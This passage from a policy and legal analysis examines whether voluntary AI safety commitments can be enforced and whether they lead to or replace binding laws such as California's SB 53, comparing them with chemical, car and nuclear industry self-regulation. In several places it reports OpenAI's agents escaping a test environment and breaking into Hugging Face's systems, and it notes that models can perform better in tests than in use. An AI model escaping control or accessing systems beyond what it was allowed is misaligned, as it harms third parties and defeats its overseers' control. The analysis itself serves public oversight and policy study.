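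Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI comes closest to relying on a voluntary commitment. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to research on keeping advanced AI under control but provided 1% to 2%. It also alleges that the company tested GPT-4o for one week when proper testing needed months, although OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems. One of the state's deception claims is that OpenAI falsely represented its safety testing as adequate.

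OpenAI made these promises on its own account. Florida does not mention the 2023 White House commitments, in which OpenAI promised internal and external red-teaming. Those commitments were already in force when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the state could have cited them as further evidence of what the company had led people to expect. It may have seen little need to, since advertisements promoting ChatGPT to parents as safe for teenagers are much easier to present to a jury.

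The eight states sued separately on 14 October. They accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless developers can show that they are aligned with human values. That restriction would go well beyond anything in the accord. OpenAI points to its parental controls and other protections for young users. Such suits can be expensive even without a federal AI law. These followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

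Two more suits concern Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026 after escaping a test environment. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued on 29 September, the day OpenAI's president signed the accord. The case is probably not a class action, although Duball calls it one. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a single nonprofit suing over its own injury, and Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* names only a public interest law nonprofit.

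LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law. It also relies on a state law, in force since January, that bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI acted autonomously. The group wants an injunction against further unauthorized access, not damages. To sue under California's unfair competition law, LASST has to show that it was harmed, and it says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief people about the attack. That is a slight injury, but California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

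California's attorney general does not have that problem, because the state can sue on the public's behalf. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. The reasoning is the same as in the privacy cases, and if it succeeds, a later plaintiff could try applying it to a statement about the accord.

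### Promises to investors

Securities law gives companies another reason to be careful about what they say. Investors can sue over a false statement if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. If the statement is in a prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors in a public offering, people who buy shares in the offering don't have to prove that the company intended to mislead them. For statements made elsewhere, investors must generally prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the falsehood caused their loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also sue.

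Courts usually dismiss investor lawsuits based on general statements such as "safety is core to our mission", because no sensible investor would rely on them. Specific statements carry more legal risk. Massey Energy, a coal company, told investors that safety came first and published favourable accident rates. After an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010, investors sued, a judge allowed the case to continue, and the company's new owner settled for $265 million. An AI developer could similarly be sued for falsely stating that an independent auditor had reviewed its controls.

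These rules matter more now that AI developers are selling shares to the public. As Duball recounts, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "errors, misalignment, or security exploits may result in real-world consequences". Such warnings protect a company only if they are honest. In 2021, an appeals court let investors sue Google's parent, Alphabet, for describing security failures as a future risk when it allegedly knew one had already happened. Anthropic is less exposed to that argument because it had already published accounts of its models breaking into other organizations' systems.

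Announcing plans in a prospectus is also risky. Congress gave listed companies legal protection for forecasts that carry suitable warnings, but it excluded initial public offerings (IPOs). A developer that wrote "we will hire an external auditor by 31 December" in its IPO prospectus would therefore have less protection than Meta would for the same sentence in an annual report.

The main weakness of this route is that it protects only investors. If a company quietly drops a safety promise and its share price never falls, investors have no loss to recover, however much danger the public faces.

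### Can a commitment define reasonable care?

Someone who sues for negligence must show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused them harm. The harm usually has to be an injury or damage to property, because courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses.

A signed commitment could help show what counts as reasonable care. Juries can consider what other companies in an industry do, and many courts also let them consider a company's own safety rules. If six leading developers have agreed that a careful company needs an outside auditor, a developer without one will find it harder to argue that it took every sensible precaution.

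But neither kind of evidence settles the question. In the best-known American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. The court held the owner liable even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. By the same reasoning, a court could find an AI company negligent even if it had kept every promise in the accord.

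The plaintiff would also have to prove that the missing precaution caused the harm. If the precaution was an audit, the plaintiff would have to show that the auditor would have found the flaw and that the company would have fixed it in time. That would be difficult if the audit would have barely begun when the harm occurred.

A person who takes on protecting others can acquire a duty to do it carefully, especially if others rely on it. Signing a pledge usually doesn't create this duty unless the company has also started the work or led someone to depend on it. Florida says that OpenAI's duties were "assumed voluntarily", but it means that OpenAI accepted them by selling ChatGPT in the state, not by signing anything.

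If every promise can be used as evidence before a jury, a company's lawyers will advise it to promise less or to use vaguer words. Some American courts give little weight to internal safety rules for this reason. The problem is smaller for an agreement like the accord, whose wording is already vague.

### Pressure outside court

Governments could make some of these promises enforceable by putting them into purchasing contracts. If the US government required its AI suppliers to have an external safety auditor, a supplier without one would be in breach of contract. A supplier that knowingly lied about it to get paid could owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. None of the accord's four steps mentions purchasing. Without such a clause, an administration can still pressure a supplier by favouring others, but the Anthropic dispute shows how easily that can turn into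 a quarrel about something else.

Loss of access is a weaker sanction. A government could stop testing a company's models or sharing classified information about threats. The company would lose useful advice, but a company trying to avoid scrutiny might be relieved.

Publicity works best when the broken promise is simple. The 60 British parliamentarians who accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments got a public reply, but no penalty followed. Their complaint depended on how to interpret "publish" and "involve". A developer's failure to appoint a promised auditor would be easier to report clearly, provided that journalists could find out about it.

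Employees are often the only people who can find out whether a company has kept its commitments. Florida's case draws heavily on former OpenAI staff, including Jan Leike, who led the team that was promised the 20% of computing power. When he left, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Duball points to a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face attack. Those warnings did not prevent the attack, but they may help the people now suing.

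Staff do not always press for more caution, though. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 for not being candid with it, nearly all the employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he returned as chief executive within days. Employees can make a company change its decisions, but many own shares in it and may not want to delay a profitable model.

Competitors have the technical knowledge to spot a broken promise and a commercial reason to expose it. If a company falsely advertises that it has passed a safety audit, a competitor that loses customers as a result can sue. But each signatory of the accord benefits from the same loose wording, so none has much reason to insist on a strict reading. Even a company that suffers direct harm may choose not to sue. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that his group sued because Hugging Face, the "obvious potential plaintiff",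 had not. Six weeks later, OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed the Paris Call.

### If a signatory has no auditor on 1 January 2027

If one of the accord's signatories missed the December deadline and had no external auditor on 1 January 2027, the consequences would depend largely on what the company said about it.

| Route | The company admits it is late | The company falsely says it has an auditor |
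|---|---|---|
| Contract law | No claim, because the government gave nothing in exchange for the promise | No claim, for the same reason |
| Deception law | A weak case, unless the company never meant to hire one | A clear falsehood, but the FTC or a state must show that it mattered to consumers |
| Securities law | Little risk, because investors know the truth | A serious risk if investors lose money when the truth comes out |
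| Negligence | No claim unless someone is harmed, and then some evidence of carelessness | The same, with a lie that would damage the company before a jury |
| Procurement | No breach unless a purchasing contract requires an auditor | Possible triple damages if a contract requires one |
| Loss of access | Possible but unlikely over a short delay | More likely, because testers need to trust the company |
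| Publicity | Critical reports for a few days | Lasting damage if someone exposes the lie |
| Employees | Little to reveal | A strong reason to speak to a regulator or a journalist |
| Other signatories | Probably silence | A possible false advertising suit |

The company could also say nothing, which is probably its safest course, since it never agreed to announce the hiring. Securities law does not generally require a company to volunteer information unless its silence makes its other statements misleading. The FTC could argue that consumers would assume the company had kept a well-publicized promise, but it would again have to show that consumers cared about the promise.

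The companies may find it hard to stay silent. Alphabet and Meta usually file their annual reports around the beginning of February, and their lawyers will have to decide what, if anything, to say about the accord. The Super Intelligence Force can ask each company, and so can the FTC, with a subpoena if necessary. If a company is merely late, the most likely result is a private conversation and a new deadline.

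The White House could improve on this without a new law by asking an executive at each company to confirm publicly, in writing, who the auditor is and when the work began. A company would then have to admit that it had missed the deadline, refuse to answer, or make a specific statement of fact that regulators and investors could hold against it.

### What if the government breaks its side?

Governments make promises too, especially about protecting the models they test. If an official at a US testing body leaked the weights of an unreleased model, the developer could quickly lose exclusive control of years of work, and anyone who downloaded the weights could remove the safeguards.

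The US government is immune from lawsuits unless Congress has agreed to allow them, so the developer could not simply sue as it would sue a competitor. Each of the several ways around this immunity has a weakness.

- **Contract.** A special federal court hears contract claims against the government. The developer would have to show that its testing agreement was a real contract and that the official who signed it had authority to bind the government.
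- **Negligence or misuse of secrets.** Congress allows some claims over wrongs by federal employees. In 2005, an appeals court allowed a drug maker to sue after the Food and Drug Administration had posted its manufacturing secrets online. The government can still defend itself by arguing that the employee acted outside the job, which is plausible if the leak was deliberate.
- **Taking of property.** In a 1984 case brought by Monsanto, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses data it had promised to keep confidential. This fits a decision to publish much better than a theft or an accident.
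- **Criminal law.** A federal employee who discloses trade secrets without permission can go to prison, but only prosecutors can bring the case, and the developer gets no money from it.

Executive Order 14409 calls for protection of confidentiality and intellectual property, but executive orders normally state that they create no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A developer would have a simpler claim in England, where courts enforce a duty of confidence against anyone who receives obviously secret information, even without a contract. The non-binding status of the UK memoranda would therefore matter less.

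Winning a lawsuit over leaked weights would not solve the developer's main problem, since no court can recall weights that strangers have copied. Preventing a leak is much more useful. A developer can help prevent one by letting testers use the model on the developer's servers instead of handing over the weights, although this makes classified testing harder because the developer might see the test questions.

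If trust breaks down, the developer can also withhold its next model. Anthropic paused some outside evaluations after the incident at UK AISI without needing a court's permission. Withholding access is the quickest remedy, and it works well against a government that depends on the developer's cooperation. It is much riskier against the US government, which has already used export controls to take a model off the market.

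## Do voluntary agreements lead to binding law or take its place?

Voluntary agreements have led to binding law in some American states and may be taking its place at the federal level. California made safety frameworks, which companies had published voluntarily, a legal requirement, and New York and Illinois passed similar laws. Congress has passed no comparable law. When asked about legislation on the day of the White House accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson responded by praising the accord.

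### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that pledges make later laws easier to write and pass. Companies try out a rule before it is legally binding, so legislators learn which parts are workable. Terms such as "frontier safety framework" acquire a shared meaning, which legislators can then use in a bill. A company already spending money to keep a pledge also has less reason to oppose a law requiring the same thing, and may even want one, because competitors that made no pledge would then face the same expense.

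The other hypothesis is that pledges reduce the pressure to pass laws. Legislators have little time and tend to act when voters are alarmed. If a president and six company leaders announce a solution, a legislator who would prefer not to vote can argue for trying it first. By the time it has clearly failed, voters may be worried about something else. Companies may sign pledges to reduce this pressure, as the economic models of regulatory threat predict.

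A single pledge can make a modest law easier to pass and a strict one harder. California's experience partly fits this pattern.

### How California made frameworks compulsory

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before Trump signed the accord. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

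These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The framework must cover the company's capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and security for unreleased model weights, among other subjects. Several of the developers' other duties also resemble promises that companies have made voluntarily.

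| Subject | Voluntary version | Duty of large developers under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Seoul commitments: publish one | Publish one, comply with it and review it every year |
| New models | 2023 White House commitments: a public report | A public report summarizing risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Changes to a framework | At the company's discretion | Publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days |
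| Serious incidents | Paris Call: explore a system for sharing alerts | Tell the state within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Risks from internal use | White House accord: internal controls | Send the state a confidential summary of any assessment, normally every three months |

A violation can cost a company up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Even for the smallest company in the top tier, the penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

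The text of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is the best evidence that voluntary frameworks led to this law. In its opening findings, the California Legislature notes that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". Legislators made this practice compulsory because some companies had done it badly. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* similarly concludes that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do, so that they compete under the same rules.

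A law built on companies' own promises can penalize a company for promising more than its competitors. SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework but does not set how strict the framework must be. If a company promises outside tests of every new model for biological risks and skips one, it can be fined, even though it may be more careful than a competitor that promised only to consider such tests. A company can also lower its standards if it publishes the change and a reason. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and SB 53 did not require it to keep such a commitment.

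Supporters see California's SB 53 partly as a way to gather evidence. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that the law relies on companies' expertise to design safety practices while giving public bodies a way to check what the companies say. What California learns can then inform stricter rules. On this view, SB 53 is an intermediate step between pledges and fuller regulation.

### What the law lost on the way

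In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then wrote SB 53. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 further after lobbying by the technology industry. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, the amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made companies' assessments of internal risks confidential.

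Another amendment narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Under the final text, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Within a year, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems but injured nobody, so the law did not cover the attack, which Wiener calls a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

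The voluntary frameworks may have contributed to California passing a less strict law by giving legislators a compromise that the industry could accept. But it is just as possible that California would have no law without them, since Governor Newsom had already rejected the stricter version.

SB 53 has at least made legal consequences possible when a developer breaks a promise. In September 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had tracked the Seoul promises, said that OpenAI might have violated the law with its latest releases. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and the group said it had not done so (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The same complaint about the Seoul commitments could only have embarrassed the company, but under SB 53 the attorney general could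 sue over it. The state's November lawsuit against OpenAI, however, rests mainly on older laws.

SB 53 could also make parts of the White House accord enforceable. If a signatory writes the promised external auditor into its California framework, it must comply with that commitment. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that falsely claimed to have an auditor could therefore face a penalty even if no customer or investor had relied on the claim.

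### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a more demanding bill. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It would also have made companies report safety incidents to the public. New York has since replicated California's law, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

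CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, and counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of it. The idea also has support on the right. A Republican proposed the Michigan bill, and AEI, a think tank that usually favours free markets, published *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The first hypothesis predicts this consensus. Legislators in several states adopted a tool that companies had already tried, while New York's ban on releasing certain models, which went beyond companies' existing practice, was harder to keep.

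The European Union proposed a binding law before it introduced a voluntary code. It proposed the AI Act more than two years before the 2023 White House commitments, so those commitments cannot have prompted the proposal. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but unlike the White House commitments, it accompanies a binding law. A company that refuses to sign the code must still obey the Act.

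### The bill that one senator stopped

On 29 September 2026, hours before the White House published the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a mandatory alternative. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), it would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have to adopt safety plans, give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

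Under Executive Order 14409, by contrast, the government gets at most 30 days, and only if the developer agrees.

Warner had asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that passes a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked the bill by objecting, so its failure is weak evidence of how a majority would have voted.

Cruz said the bill would give the board and the department too much power, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with what he called a patchwork of state laws, warned against legislating hastily, and described AI as a race with China. None of these reasons depended on the accord. He said he shared the safety concerns and was still working on his own bill on catastrophic risks with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar.

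Johnson's response fits better with the hypothesis that voluntary agreements take the place of binding law. When asked outside the White House about regulation, he promised that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to any bill, and pointed to the accord instead. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies preparing enormous share offerings would regulate themselves at the expense of their shareholders.

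Not all Republicans agreed with Johnson. In a newspaper article that day, Josh Hawley called for mandatory testing before release. Thom Tillis suggested convening the industry to learn "what sort of self-imposed regs they think they can operate within", which could lead to some form of certification. His suggestion follows the first hypothesis, with voluntary rules as the starting point for something more formal. Warner has promised to keep pushing his bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

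### Attempts to override state laws

The second hypothesis would become much more plausible if Congress overrode the state laws and put nothing binding in their place. Congress could do this through pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

In 2025, Congress considered a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and, in one version, tied $42 billion in broadband funding to it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for matters such as children's online safety. Blackburn then withdrew from the deal, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*, and the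 Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision.

Later proposals have combined pre-emption with federal rules. In June 2026 two House members, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, drafted a bill that would override state laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The draft that Senate negotiators discussed in September would also have overridden state laws, but in return it would have let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could have demanded proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent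 harm.

The 2025 moratorium would have left companies' voluntary commitments as the main restraint on frontier models in the United States. The September draft, by contrast, would have replaced SB 53 with something stronger in at least one respect, because it included a power to block releases, which SB 53 does not give California.

SB 53 also allows California to accept compliance with a federal guidance document in place of the state's own rules on reporting incidents, provided that the document's standards are at least roughly as strict. A company that chose this option and then failed to follow the guidance would violate state law, so California could make a non-binding federal text enforceable. The White House accord would not qualify, because it contains no duty to report incidents.

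California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A voluntary federal testing agreement could therefore override part of the law if a court treated the agreement as a contract and it required secrecy about something the law requires developers to publish. No such conflict has come to light.

### How an executive order disappeared

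Executive action can turn pledges into policy much faster than legislation, but the next president can undo it just as fast. The 2023 White House commitments contributed to Executive Order 14110, which Biden issued later that year. Senator Ted Cruz objected that the order directed NIST to guide agencies and industry in developing standards "by which to regulate AI", according to MeriTalk.

While Biden was still in office, the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have established the US AI Safety Institute in law. Senator Ted Cruz opposed it as an attempt to codify what Biden had told NIST to do. The institute's guidelines would have been voluntary, but a later administration would have needed Congress to abolish the institute.

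Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, the month he took office. That June, his commerce secretary renamed the institute and redirected its work simply by announcing the changes.

The 2023 commitments have formally outlasted Biden's executive order, which built on them, because no president had to renew them. That matters little if nobody checks whether companies still keep them. Executive Order 14409 could be revoked, as Biden's order was, and a future president could ignore the White House accord without revoking anything.

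### Britain puts principles first

Three years after the Bletchley Park summit, Britain still relies on AI developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the Manchester Compact to come before a domestic AI bill.

This order is defensible because the strongest models come from American companies, and a British law that conflicted with later international rules might soon need rewriting. But Parliament could do some things without waiting for other countries. It could require developers that sell in Britain to give UK AISI early access to their models, which would have been useful in September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it. Waiting for the G20 also gives the United States and China influence over when Britain legislates. Britain is the clearest current example of a government choosing to pursue a non-binding text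 before a binding one, though the non-binding text would replace a law only if the bill never came.

### What the companies asked for

OpenAI opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It said the state should amend the law "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The attack is the obvious explanation for the change. OpenAI also had less to lose from supporting SB 53 by then, because it already had to comply with it.

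Transformer reported that Meta and Microsoft joined OpenAI in endorsing the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have created a public body to issue voluntary guidelines. Their support shows that the companies did not oppose every federal AI law, but because the guidelines would have been voluntary, endorsing the bill committed them to very little.

PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that by mid-September 2026, technology executives were publicly calling for regulation while Trump and Congress held back. Two weeks later, six company leaders signed an accord stating only that it may in time make sense to turn its steps into law. A company's position on a particular bill, including the amendments it requests, is much better evidence of what it wants than a general call for regulation, which leaves open how strict the rules should be and who should enforce them.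 The amendments to SB 53 show that industry pressure can weaken a bill even when companies accept the principle behind it.

### What can timing show?

The main sequences differ considerably.

| Place | Voluntary step | Binding law | Evidence of a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Company frameworks from 2023; Seoul commitments, 2024 | SB 53, in force January 2026 | The legislature cited the frameworks and their shortcomings |
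| European Union | Code of practice under the AI Act | The AI Act, proposed in 2021 | The voluntary text depends on the law |
| US federal government | Commitments, 2023; accord, 2026 | None for frontier models | Johnson pointed to the accord when asked about regulation |
| Britain | Access by consent since 2023 | None | The government wants international principles first |

Timing is most useful for ruling out explanations. The accord came too late to have stopped Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which had failed on a request for unanimous consent by 17 September (The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)). Its publication did not stall the talks between Cruz and Klobuchar either. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported at 4:43 on the morning of the signing that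 the talks were at a standstill and that there would be no committee action before the election. Senators might have held back because they expected a deal at the White House, but Cruz blamed the lack of bipartisan agreement and said he was frustrated by it.

It is much harder to show from timing that a pledge caused or prevented a law. The attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents in the summer of 2026 led OpenAI to ask for a stronger law in California, gave senators an argument for Warner's bill, and put pressure on the companies to sign a pledge. When one event prompts both pledges and bills, they will appear at about the same time even if neither affects the other. Even when a law follows a pledge, as binding emission limits followed the European car makers' voluntary agreement, it might have come sooner without the pledge.

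The case that voluntary agreements lead to binding law is stronger than the case that they take its place, because California's legislators explained in the law itself how they had used the companies' frameworks. The evidence that agreements replace law is mostly circumstantial. Johnson gave other reasons for not legislating, including a lack of consensus, and Congress had failed to pass a frontier AI law for years before the accord existed.

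The next Congress will provide a better test. Democrats are set to control both chambers from January 2027, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks this could bring a federal standard. A bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto. Legislators could copy the accord's auditors and board committees into a bill, but opponents could also use the accord to delay one by arguing that Congress should first wait for the auditors' findings, which have no deadline.

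## How did earlier voluntary agreements between governments and industries turn out?

Earlier voluntary agreements worked best when someone outside the company could measure its performance and penalise it for doing badly. American nuclear operators, who face both a regulator and an insurer, improved greatly after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. European car makers cut their carbon dioxide emissions but missed their target, and chemical companies in a safety programme reduced pollution no faster than companies outside it.

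Industry associations, not governments, created the nuclear and chemical programmes. Both programmes are still good comparisons for the White House accord, which also relies on companies to supervise themselves. Researchers have also studied the chemical programme unusually carefully.

### European car makers and carbon dioxide

In 1998, the European car makers' association, ACEA, promised the European Commission that by 2008 its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre (g/km). The Japanese and Korean associations made the same promise for 2009. According to DieselNet's *EU*, a guide to vehicle emission rules, ACEA's target was a 25% cut from the 1995 level of 186 g/km, and the three associations' members sold about 90% of the vehicles in the EU. IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005) explains that the associations wanted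 to avoid legislation.

The target was much more precise than anything in the AI agreements, and the Commission reported on progress every year. By 2003, the average new car emitted about 164 g/km, almost 12% less than in 1995. That was just under half of the promised cut, with five years left to make the rest. In 2008, the average was still about 154 g/km, so the industry had made roughly 70% of the cut. Some of the reduction came from buyers switching to diesel, which several governments taxed less than petrol.

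The members of each association had to meet the target together, so no single company was responsible for missing it. A maker of large cars could hope that makers of small ones would bring the average down. Outsiders could see the results, but an analyst at the World Resources Institute complained in IEMA's *Carmakers fail to deliver on CO2 cuts fuel consumption* (2006) that nobody knew how the companies intended to reach the target. ACEA's spokesman said in the same article that manufacturers had supplied the emissions figures themselves until member states took over in 2003.

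In February 2007, the Commission concluded that the industry had made progress but that the EU would miss its own goal of 120 g/km by 2012 without further measures, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009). The regulation set a binding average of 130 g/km from 2012, gave each manufacturer its own target and imposed fines for exceeding it. In *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), the campaign group Transport & Environment considers the industry's broken promise the inspiration for the law. The group also reports that car makers began selling more fuel-efficient versions of their models in 2008, partly because they expected regulation and partly because of oil prices and new car taxes.

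New cars averaged about 127 g/km of CO2 in laboratory tests by 2013, which met the legal limit early. Emissions on the road fell much less, partly because manufacturers had learned to exploit loopholes in the test. A numerical target for AI models would have the same problem, since models can also do better in a test than in use.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to join.

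The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify how much pollution was acceptable. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could satisfy the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Each chief executive signed an annual self-assessment, which no outsider had to verify. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so.

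King and Lenox tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which American factories must report their emissions, and studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Their method had four steps:

1. They added up each facility's emissions of 246 chemicals, giving more weight to the more toxic ones.
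2. They estimated what a facility of that size, in that part of the industry, would normally emit.
3. They compared the two figures. If a paint factory with 200 workers would normally emit 100 units and actually emitted 120, it did worse than expected.
4. They averaged the results for each company's facilities and measured how the average changed from year to year.

Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began, and King and Lenox's main analysis found that they then improved more slowly than non-members. A second analysis, which controlled for lasting differences between companies, found no statistically significant effect of membership, but it relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Together, the results suggest that membership did not speed up improvement, with weaker evidence that it slowed it.

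The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same period, so someone who looked only at members would probably have called Responsible Care a success.

Later research reached a harsher conclusion about pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of progress. Companies that choose to join may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their emissions, and the study tried to correct for this. One of its techniques used conditions at a company's other plants, which might lead the company to join without directly changing pollution at the plant in question.

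The same two researchers found a much better result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3%. A different statistical method gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The two results are compatible. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own staff, so managers have a strong reason to use safety advice from other members. Toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If AI developers respond similarly, their regular meetings under the accord could help to prevent the theft of model weights, which would badly hurt the company itself, but do less to reduce dangers that mainly affect the public.

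From 2005, the association required outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents either. A likely reason is that the certifiers examined a company's management system, not how much it emitted. These findings are discouraging for the White House accord, because its auditors are also supposed to check whether a company's controls work as the company intended.

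Responsible Care still exists, and the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits. It also reports a 6% reduction in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but it does not compare members with non-members.

### Nuclear operators inspecting one another

In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear companies responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced plant operators to inspect every American nuclear power station against standards the industry has agreed on. The reviews are private but highly critical, and top executives from every station take part, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

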